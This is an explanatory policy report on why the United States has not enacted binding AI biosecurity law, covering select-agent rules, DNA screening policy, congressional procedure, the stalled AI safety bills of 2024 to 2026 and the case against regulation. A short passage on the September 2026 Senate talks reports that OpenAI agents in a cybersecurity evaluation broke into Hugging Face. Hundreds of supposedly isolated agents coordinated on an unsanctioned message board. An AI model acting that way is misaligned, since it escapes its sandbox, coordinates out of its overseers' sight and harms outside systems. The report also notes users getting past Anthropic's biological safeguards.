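# Why the United States Has Not Passed Binding AI Biosecurity Law

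## What AI biosecurity rules would cover and how US law stands

Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the means of making them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Much of modern biology is dual-use, meaning that the same method can be used for good or harm. A technique for studying how a virus spreads, for example, may help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make the virus spread faster. AI raises biosecurity concerns because systems that now assist biologists at many stages of their work might also assist a would-be bioterrorist at some of those stages. As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers to guard against such misuse, and none requires every seller of synthetic DNA to check its orders. Bills on both subjects have been introduced in Congress but have stalled.

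### Chatbots and biological design tools

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matter for biosecurity mainly because so many people can use them. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, they can help a user search the literature, reason through laboratory protocols and fix experiments that go wrong, and they can partly replace the hands-on knowledge that scientists build up over decades. This is usually called uplift, the added ability that AI gives a person to complete a harmful task. How much uplift current models give is disputed.

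Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, which researchers use to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological sequences. They would probably be of little use to a beginner, but they might help an expert develop a more harmful pathogen or a new one. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the model Evo 2 as a sign of how fast the tools are improving. Many of them are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without going through a company.

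Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2026) described the two dangers as diffusion (more people able to do harm) and amplification (skilled people able to do more of it), which together complicate the uniform approach governments have taken to weapons of mass destruction. Legislators would have difficulty covering both the chatbots that a few companies offer to hundreds of millions of users and specialist tools such as those from university groups, because a rule written for either would miss the other.

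Neither kind of system makes anything physical. Someone still has to turn the design into DNA and the DNA into a working organism, and AI-generated designs may not be viable, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated 16 November), a brief from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm. But the brief also reports a concern from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect.

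Telling misuse from research is hard even for the company that runs the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional access blocks. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

### Four points at which a rule could apply

Legislators could impose duties at any of four points between the computer and the finished organism. First, they could require AI developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Second, they could require holders of sensitive biological data and makers of design tools to control access. Third, they could require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the benchtop machines that produce it in the buyer's own laboratory, to screen customers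 and orders. Fourth, they could require laboratories to register, admit inspectors or seek approval for the riskiest experiments. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends federal rules at all four points. CSIS identifies model safeguards and the oversight of DNA synthesis as the critical choke points.

Existing federal law regulates laboratory work most strictly and computer work least. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, regulates the possession, use and transfer of select agents, a federal list of 63 pathogens and toxins that includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. A laboratory must register before it may hold a select agent, and everyone who works with the agents must first pass an FBI security assessment. Inspectors can arrive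 unannounced. In 2024, 230 institutions were registered and inspectors made 196 inspections. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and up to five years in prison in criminal cases. The program can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which stops its work with select agents.

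The Congressional Research Service concludes that no other overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties. This law covers only certain agents and toxins. An AI model is neither, so its developer has nothing to register. A separate criminal statute forbids making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, but it does not require precautions from a company whose product an attacker used.

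For research beyond the list, the government relies on its power as a funder. On 28 July 2026, the administration released a new policy for all federal agencies, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Borderline projects go to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

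A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Funding agreements must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a suit for damages. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up internal review panels. An earlier suspension of federally funded research of this kind stays in force until the new oversight system is in place.

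A company or institute that takes no federal life-sciences money is exempt from nearly all of this. The policy only encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may count against later applications. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such research at every US entity would take "additional statutory action".

The policy also leaves most computational work unrestricted. Researchers may build models and software, and even use them to design novel biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country the government has designated. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to physically create or modify the agent. A university group could therefore use a federal grant to train a design tool on virus genomes without falling under the prohibition. The U.S. government promises only that the White House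 Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. Almost no binding federal rule therefore deals specifically with biological data and design tools.

Rules for the sale of DNA also depend on federal money. DNA synthesis screening means checking orders and customers for signs of danger, particularly checking orders for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that experts link to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers that screen. For other sales, sellers decide whether to screen.

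Federal law mostly leaves the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to regulate themselves. Congress has enacted no statute that gives any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. A few states, including California, have transparency laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get approval before release. Companies also set their own policies. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that describes how it assesses and reduces biological and other risks, and it offers up to $50,000 to outsiders who find a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and be accountable to a government agency.

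### Who is bound, and who can undo it

People speak loosely of AI "rules", and the word covers instruments of very different strength.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, with the regulations agencies issue under it (select agent rules) | Everyone within its terms, public or private | Fines, prison or loss of registration, as Congress provides | Congress, by a new law; agencies can amend their regulations within the statute's limits |
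| Executive order (Order 14292 on biological research) | Federal agencies; private parties only where a statute gives the president that power | None of its own for private parties | The president or any successor, by a new order |
| Funding condition (the July 2026 research policy) | Those who take the money | Loss of current funding and a bar on new funding | The executive branch, unless Congress has written the condition into law |
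| Voluntary commitment (OpenAI's framework) | The company that makes it | Usually none beyond damage to its reputation | The company, at any time |

The executive branch can easily undo its own policies, as it showed in May 2025. The Biden administration had issued a policy on risky pathogen research in 2024, and universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed Order 14292 on 5 May, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, the July 2026 policy, came more than ten months after that deadline. The order also called for revising the 2024 conditions on buying synthetic DNA.

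In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to put the funding condition for DNA screening into statute to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". It argued that companies are unlikely to invest in screening if the requirement might disappear. Removing the condition would then take another act of Congress.

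### How a bill gets through Congress, or fails to

Statutes are hard to pass, which also makes them durable. A bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject, and the chair largely decides whether it gets a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Much AI legislation in the Senate falls to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In September 2026, Cruz said the committee was working on a possible AI markup but wondered whether the parties could agree, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

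Responsibility for biosecurity is split among dozens of agencies, none of which has the primary task of preventing biological threats, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). Different committees oversee those agencies, so several chairs can claim jurisdiction over a bill that covers health, agriculture and homeland security. If a House committee is reluctant to advance a bill, a majority of 218 members can sign a discharge petition and then move to bring the bill to the floor, as Beth (2015) explains in *The Discharge Rule in the House*.

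A simple majority of the Senate can pass a bill but usually cannot end debate on it, so opponents can filibuster by continuing to talk or threatening to. To end debate, 16 senators must file a cloture motion. The Senate then normally waits until the second day of session after the filing, when three-fifths of all senators (60 if no seats are vacant) must vote for the motion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), most bills go through this process at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

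All this uses up floor time, which the Senate is always short of. Most bills that pass there do so by unanimous consent, which takes minutes, but a single senator can block it by objecting. A bill with 70 supporters and one determined opponent must therefore compete for days of floor time with judicial nominations, budgets and the majority leader's other priorities. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters in September 2026 that he saw no AI proposal far enough along to get a vote, and pointed to the crowded calendar.

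Sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to must-pass bills, which Congress passes regularly, such as the annual defense authorization or the spending bills. Few members will vote down the whole package over one provision. However, the leaders who negotiate the final text can quietly drop these additions. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

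Much of this bargaining happens during the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and 3 January, when outgoing members still hold their seats. Every Congress since 2000 has held one. Between 2000 and 2024, these sessions produced 49 regular spending acts and often the defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026). Any bill still pending when a Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one.

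The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has called for a select committee on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Either committee might take up AI biosecurity, but neither would change the number of votes a bill needs. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Hickenlooper (2026) to the rival candidates for majority leader, so they would need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. The administration favors light regulation of AI and could veto a bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full Senate would require at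 least eleven Republican votes.

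## Where federal AI safety bills have stalled

Members of Congress have tried since late 2024 to place legal duties on AI developers, and none of their bills has become law. Most of the bills deal with catastrophic risk in general. Biological weapons appear beside cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and loss of human control over AI systems, so a rule on biological misuse has had to wait while Congress argues about AI as a whole. (S. 3741, a Senate bill on orders for synthetic DNA, is a separate effort.)

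| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main requirement | Agency in charge | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Senators Romney (R) and Reed (D) | Review of frontier models' safeguards before release | New office in Commerce | Lapsed when the Congress ended |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of advanced AI | Energy | No floor vote |
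| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks | Commerce | No floor vote |
| Kill-switch bill | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | A way to shut down powerful models | Homeland Security | No floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Senator Sanders (I) and Representative Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligent AI | New Department of AI | Not enacted |
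| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (September 2026) | Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care, with power to block unsafe models | Commerce | No agreed text by 29 September |
| AI Safety Board bill (September 2026) | Senators Warner (D) and Schatz (D) | Government access 45 days before release | New board in Commerce | Cruz objected on the Senate floor |

### Bills to review and test models

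Five senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review, before release, frontier models' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse. The Congress had only about two weeks left, and Romney was retiring. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025 before any committee had time to work on it.

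The Future of AI Innovation Act, a much milder measure with far better prospects, failed in the same weeks. It would have given statutory authority to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), bills of this kind had industry backing and broad support in both parties, and their sponsors hoped to attach them to must-pass legislation. A few Republican senators held out, including Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

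In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI systems and estimate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which already do classified work on nuclear weapons, so it could test for dangers that a company cannot openly discuss. Hawley told Raw Story that the bill was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

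The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites, and they argued that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that the bill would make sure it continued. The testing program could also cover biological weapons, but the two senators based their case for urgency on cybersecurity.

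### Bills to disclose, shut down or ban

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a transparency bill. It would require large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models, with information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In exchange, it would block state laws on AI development for three years. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, written before the bill came out, predicted that it would reflect standards from California, Illinois and New York.

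The bill lost support among some Democrats and some AI safety advocates because of that exchange, according to Roll Call. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, still cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, and Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". The larger obstacle was the House leadership. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and signaled that the House would not act before the midterm elections.

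Other members proposed a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system that has become dangerous. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring one in powerful frontier models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred to let the companies control the switch. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill on 16 September because a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

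A kill switch is better suited to a system that escapes control than to biological misuse. Shutting down a model would stop it from giving further help, but it would not take back instructions that a user already had or disable copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would reduce biological risk indirectly, by holding back the most capable models. It has not become law,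 and Johnson has said that such a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

Congress came closest to a binding rule in Senate talks among Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota), Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota). Thune and Klobuchar's new bill built on an AI accountability bill they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Its path through the Commerce Committee was uncertain from the start. Cruz had been considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July, but he would probably want the administration's approval first, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that he then cancelled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Klobuchar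 promised that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the recess, MLex reported.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", made the risks of advanced AI much easier for legislators to picture. A brief independent investigation published in August by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

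An Anthropic researcher's resignation added to the pressure, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of the companies' products. People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motive for the Senate bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Klobuchar had already promised a bill, so the resignation probably did more to speed up the work than to start it.

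*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. Although the alarm that month was mostly about hacking and loss of control, biology was central to the bill's stated purpose. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

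A day later, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, made the main terms public. The bill would apply only to the most capable models. It would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, including the use of AI to design biological weapons.

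A duty of care requires more of a company than a transparency law does. A developer that published a weak safety plan might still have complied with the FRONTIER Act, but under a duty of care, the government could argue that the plan itself was unreasonable, for example because the developer knew its model could help a user make a pathogen and released it without adequate safeguards. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

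Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how strong this power should be. If an agency could block a model on its own, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. If the agency first had to persuade a judge, the company could release the model unless the government won.

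### Who would test the models

The senators could not agree on who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to assess whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop a biological or nuclear weapon. Cantwell had given feedback earlier but was not in the talks at that point. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described her public criticism as one of the disagreements by 11 September.

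The choice of tester affects whether a duty of care would work. If the commerce secretary can only ask a company for proof, the secretary has to rely on experiments that the company chose and ran. A national laboratory could run its own tests, including classified ones on pathogens, but it would need early access to the model and enough staff to avoid delaying the release for long. Roll Call reported that Republicans stressed that industry should be involved in setting any federal standard. Cantwell said on the Senate floor that she wanted "independent testing and real safeguards", and she opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws.

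Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)…* reports that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, citing Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions. Although the account relies on unnamed sources, it matches the other reports in describing negotiators who broadly accepted that the government should act but disagreed about how much power to give it.

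The talks had stalled by 29 September, as Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### An objection and a voluntary accord

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It was so new that it had no number. Under the terms described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report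 safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said the request was "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, doubted that companies preparing for enormous initial public offerings would put safety ahead of their share price unless the law required it.

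Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that a federal law deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, cited competition with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

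Cruz's complaint about haste had some merit. The Senate had held no markup on the bill, which would have given a new federal body power over a major industry, and passing it by unanimous consent would have left no opportunity to amend it. The complaint was a weaker argument against legislating at all, because Cruz chaired the committee that could have held the markup. Warner's request did at least put Cruz's objections on the record. As in the private talks, the main one was about who should have the power to enforce the rules.

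President Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch with technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Afterwards Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to writing a bill. He praised an industry statement of principles that described internal controls and outside review. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

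The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps for doing so. Unlike Warner's bill, this voluntary accord gives no agency a legal right to see a model before release. The signatories left room for later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, similarly wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, perhaps with a form of certification, and thought Congress could then write some of them into law.

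### Why the bills stopped

Lack of time is the simplest explanation, and a good one for some of the bills. Romney and Reed had two weeks to pass theirs. In September 2026, the House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November election and the Senate for three, according to Rozen. CBS News's *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. In the Senate's last week before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure, a weak bill on the cost of the electricity that AI uses.

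The calendar only partly explains why the bills stalled. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had waited a full year for a vote. Cruz himself cancelled the summer markup, and he and Klobuchar still had no agreement to bring to a committee when they acknowledged the standstill in September. More weeks in session would have helped them only if they could have settled the questions about testing and enforcement.

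Those disagreements over substance were the main obstacle in the September talks, and they did not simply follow party lines. Hawley, a Republican, wrote in *The Washington Post* on 29 September that testing models before release should be mandatory. Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated with Cruz, while Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, publicly asked for more. Anthropic supports binding rules in general but objected to one of the proposed powers. A senator could therefore support AI regulation in principle and oppose every bill on offer.

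These differences were harder to settle because members also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal would give the work to the Energy Department, Warner would give it to a board inside Commerce, and Lieu and Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan preferred Commerce because it would keep safety work "out in the open", away from the national security agencies. For biological risk, the Energy Department's laboratories are better equipped to handle secret information about weapons, but outsiders would find it harder to check their conclusions or notice if testing became lax. The choice of department can also change which congressional committee has oversight, so a member may have institutional reasons to prefer one version of the same test.

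Partisanship mattered most in December 2024, when Cruz linked bipartisan bills to the Biden administration. By 2026 members of both parties were pushing for rules, but the majority party still decided which bills reached a vote. Republicans ran both chambers, and Trump had called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Republican leaders therefore had little reason to give floor time to a bill that divided their members and that the president might veto. A Republican bill setting national standards would also have needed votes from at least seven Senate Democrats, according to *AI Tech Brief*, a newsletter that called the Senate "the central bottleneck" for a national AI framework.

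These causes mattered to different degrees for each bill. Romney and Reed ran out of time. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft failed mainly on substance, while the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill needed leaders willing to schedule a vote. A single objection blocked Warner's bill, but a party-line split over enforcement and state laws would probably also have defeated it in a full debate.

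### After the midterms

Democratic control from January 2027 will remove some of these obstacles. Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Cruz will lose the power to schedule markups in the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who is next in line for the chair, has already set out her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the House, a new speaker could bring a bill to a vote without Johnson's consent and pass it with Democratic votes alone.

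The Senate will be harder, because Republicans will still be able to filibuster. A bill closer to Cantwell's position, with mandatory government testing and less preemption of state law, might pass committee more easily than the September draft but get fewer Republican votes on the floor. Hawley is an obvious candidate to support it, but Democrats would need several more Republicans.

Democrats also disagree about how ambitious to be. Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Casar's priorities for the next Congress include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason. Members who favor testing and disclosure have begun to organize separately. Democratic Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer are joining Moran to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's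 *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides rejected the idea that Congress must choose between doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus can recruit supporters and draft common proposals but cannot send a bill to the floor.

Several Democrats want to create a new committee for that purpose. Lieu has privately urged party leaders to form a bipartisan select committee in the House, according to Solender, and Hickenlooper wants one as well. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has joined Van Hollen in calling for a joint committee of both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

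Slotkin's precedent, the atomic energy committee, could send legislation to both chambers, whereas most joint committees can only study a subject and hold hearings. An AI committee with similar authority could write a single bill covering models, biological data and laboratories, which now fall to different committees. It would also take work away from the standing committees, including the one Cantwell is about to lead, so their chairs would have reason to resist. Congress could avoid that conflict by creating a committee that could only investigate. Its members might gain expertise, but any bill they recommended would still go to the standing committees for markup.

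## The case against new binding rules

The next AI bill will face objections that Cruz, the White House and much of the technology industry have made for years. In 2024 Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm published an op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". According to Lawfare, it opened by praising President Clinton's light-touch approach to the early internet. Cruz proposed the same approach for AI in a September 2025 framework, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents as a way to make safe AI easier to deploy.

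The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the most detailed case against new binding rules. It claims to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups, and it has money at stake. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), it calls itself a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. Most of its arguments concern AI in general, and some apply to biological weapons much better than others.

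### Punish misuse and leave the tool alone

The firm mainly argues that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how companies build it. It reasons that a general-purpose tool has many more good uses than bad ones, so restrictions on the tool fall mostly on people who mean no harm. It also argues that the law can already punish anyone who does harm, whatever tool they used.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, writes that no single law dictates how to build a computer, and that a murderer is guilty whether or not the weapon was a hammer. He adds that Congress put no duties on the basic protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who used them to break the law were still held responsible.

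This reasoning works well for fraud, where the victim can sue and the police can usually look for a living suspect, but badly for an act that could kill very many people. An attacker who expects to die or never be identified has little reason to fear prison, and a conviction would come after the epidemic. No company could compensate millions of victims. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the gravest AI risks as externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction, and argues that markets handle these poorly.

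Congress has already accepted this reply for dangerous pathogens. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory must register before it holds anthrax, however good its intentions. Even so, Perault's argument gives legislators a reason to keep duties on developers narrow. The risk of mass death may justify testing whether a model can help people work with pathogens, but it does not justify requiring a license for all AI development.

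Lawsuits offer a middle course, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Weil, Arnold and Bullock write in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that liability with the right scope is compatible with innovation and suits uncertain conditions. Opponents of regulation disagree about liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would shield developers from lawsuits. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, would let state courts keep hearing injury claims. If Congress adopted the shield without new duties, the attacker might be the only one legally responsible for an attack.

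### Biological weapons are already illegal

In a September 2026 post quoted by Roll Call, Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Applied to biology, this argument starts from strong existing law. Making or possessing a biological weapon is a federal crime that carries up to life in prison, and the law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors need not wait for a finished weapon. Perault observes that these laws contain no exception for AI. On this view, the government needs better enforcement, perhaps including technical training for prosecutors, rather than a new prohibition.

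The argument succeeds against a proposal to create a special crime of AI-assisted bioterrorism, because that crime would add little to existing law. But the existing crime depends on what the accused knew and intended, so it does not cover a company that releases a model with weak safeguards, hoping nobody will abuse it. Bills such as Hawley and Blumenthal's target that company's precautions instead.

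In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz asks the Justice Department and other agencies to map how current law applies to AI, identify gaps and recommend targeted fixes. The lack of any duty to take precautions looks like such a gap.

More evidence supports Trump's claim about regulatory power than the post suggests. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it shut the models down for everyone. The government can therefore stop a model without a new statute. However, export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they do not set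 a biological safety standard for developers to meet.

### The added risk is unproven

Would-be attackers could find dangerous information in textbooks and through search engines long before chatbots existed. A rule on AI can therefore prevent only the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to those sources. Opponents of new rules argue that if nobody has shown this added risk to be large, Congress should measure it before imposing duties. In its roadmap, Andreessen Horowitz proposes that any new law on AI harms focus on marginal risk, and that a federal technical office test models for abilities that could help with biological and other weapons.

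Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, names Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, among those who do not see an imminent threat.

The demand for a baseline is sound, since a model that only repeats a textbook should not trigger a burdensome duty. But the case against binding rules does not follow so easily from it, because companies hold much of the evidence. A federal office can measure what a model adds only if it has access to the model, preferably before release and without some of the safeguards. If developers may refuse, the office will know least about the least cooperative ones. The argument therefore supports a legal duty to submit the most capable models for testing, even if it does not yet support a power to block them.

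Even if each new model adds little to the one before it, several years of models may together add a great deal. A test that uses only tools already on the market as its baseline could miss the cumulative change.

The firm also contends in its roadmap that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. The passage is about cyberattacks, where a defender can sometimes repair software within hours. Biological defense is slower because public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, as the Belfer Center points out, and a vaccine then takes months to develop and distribute.

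### A statute would preserve today's guesses

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors light regulation, recommends "strategic forbearance". It advised the White House science office that prescriptive rules could stifle AI before anyone knows what it can do (ICLE, 2025). It argues that waiting has what economists call option value, because AI's future is very uncertain, better information will arrive, and the costs of regulation are irreversible. In the meantime, ICLE would have the government gather evidence and apply laws that do not single out any technology, such as those on fraud and product safety.

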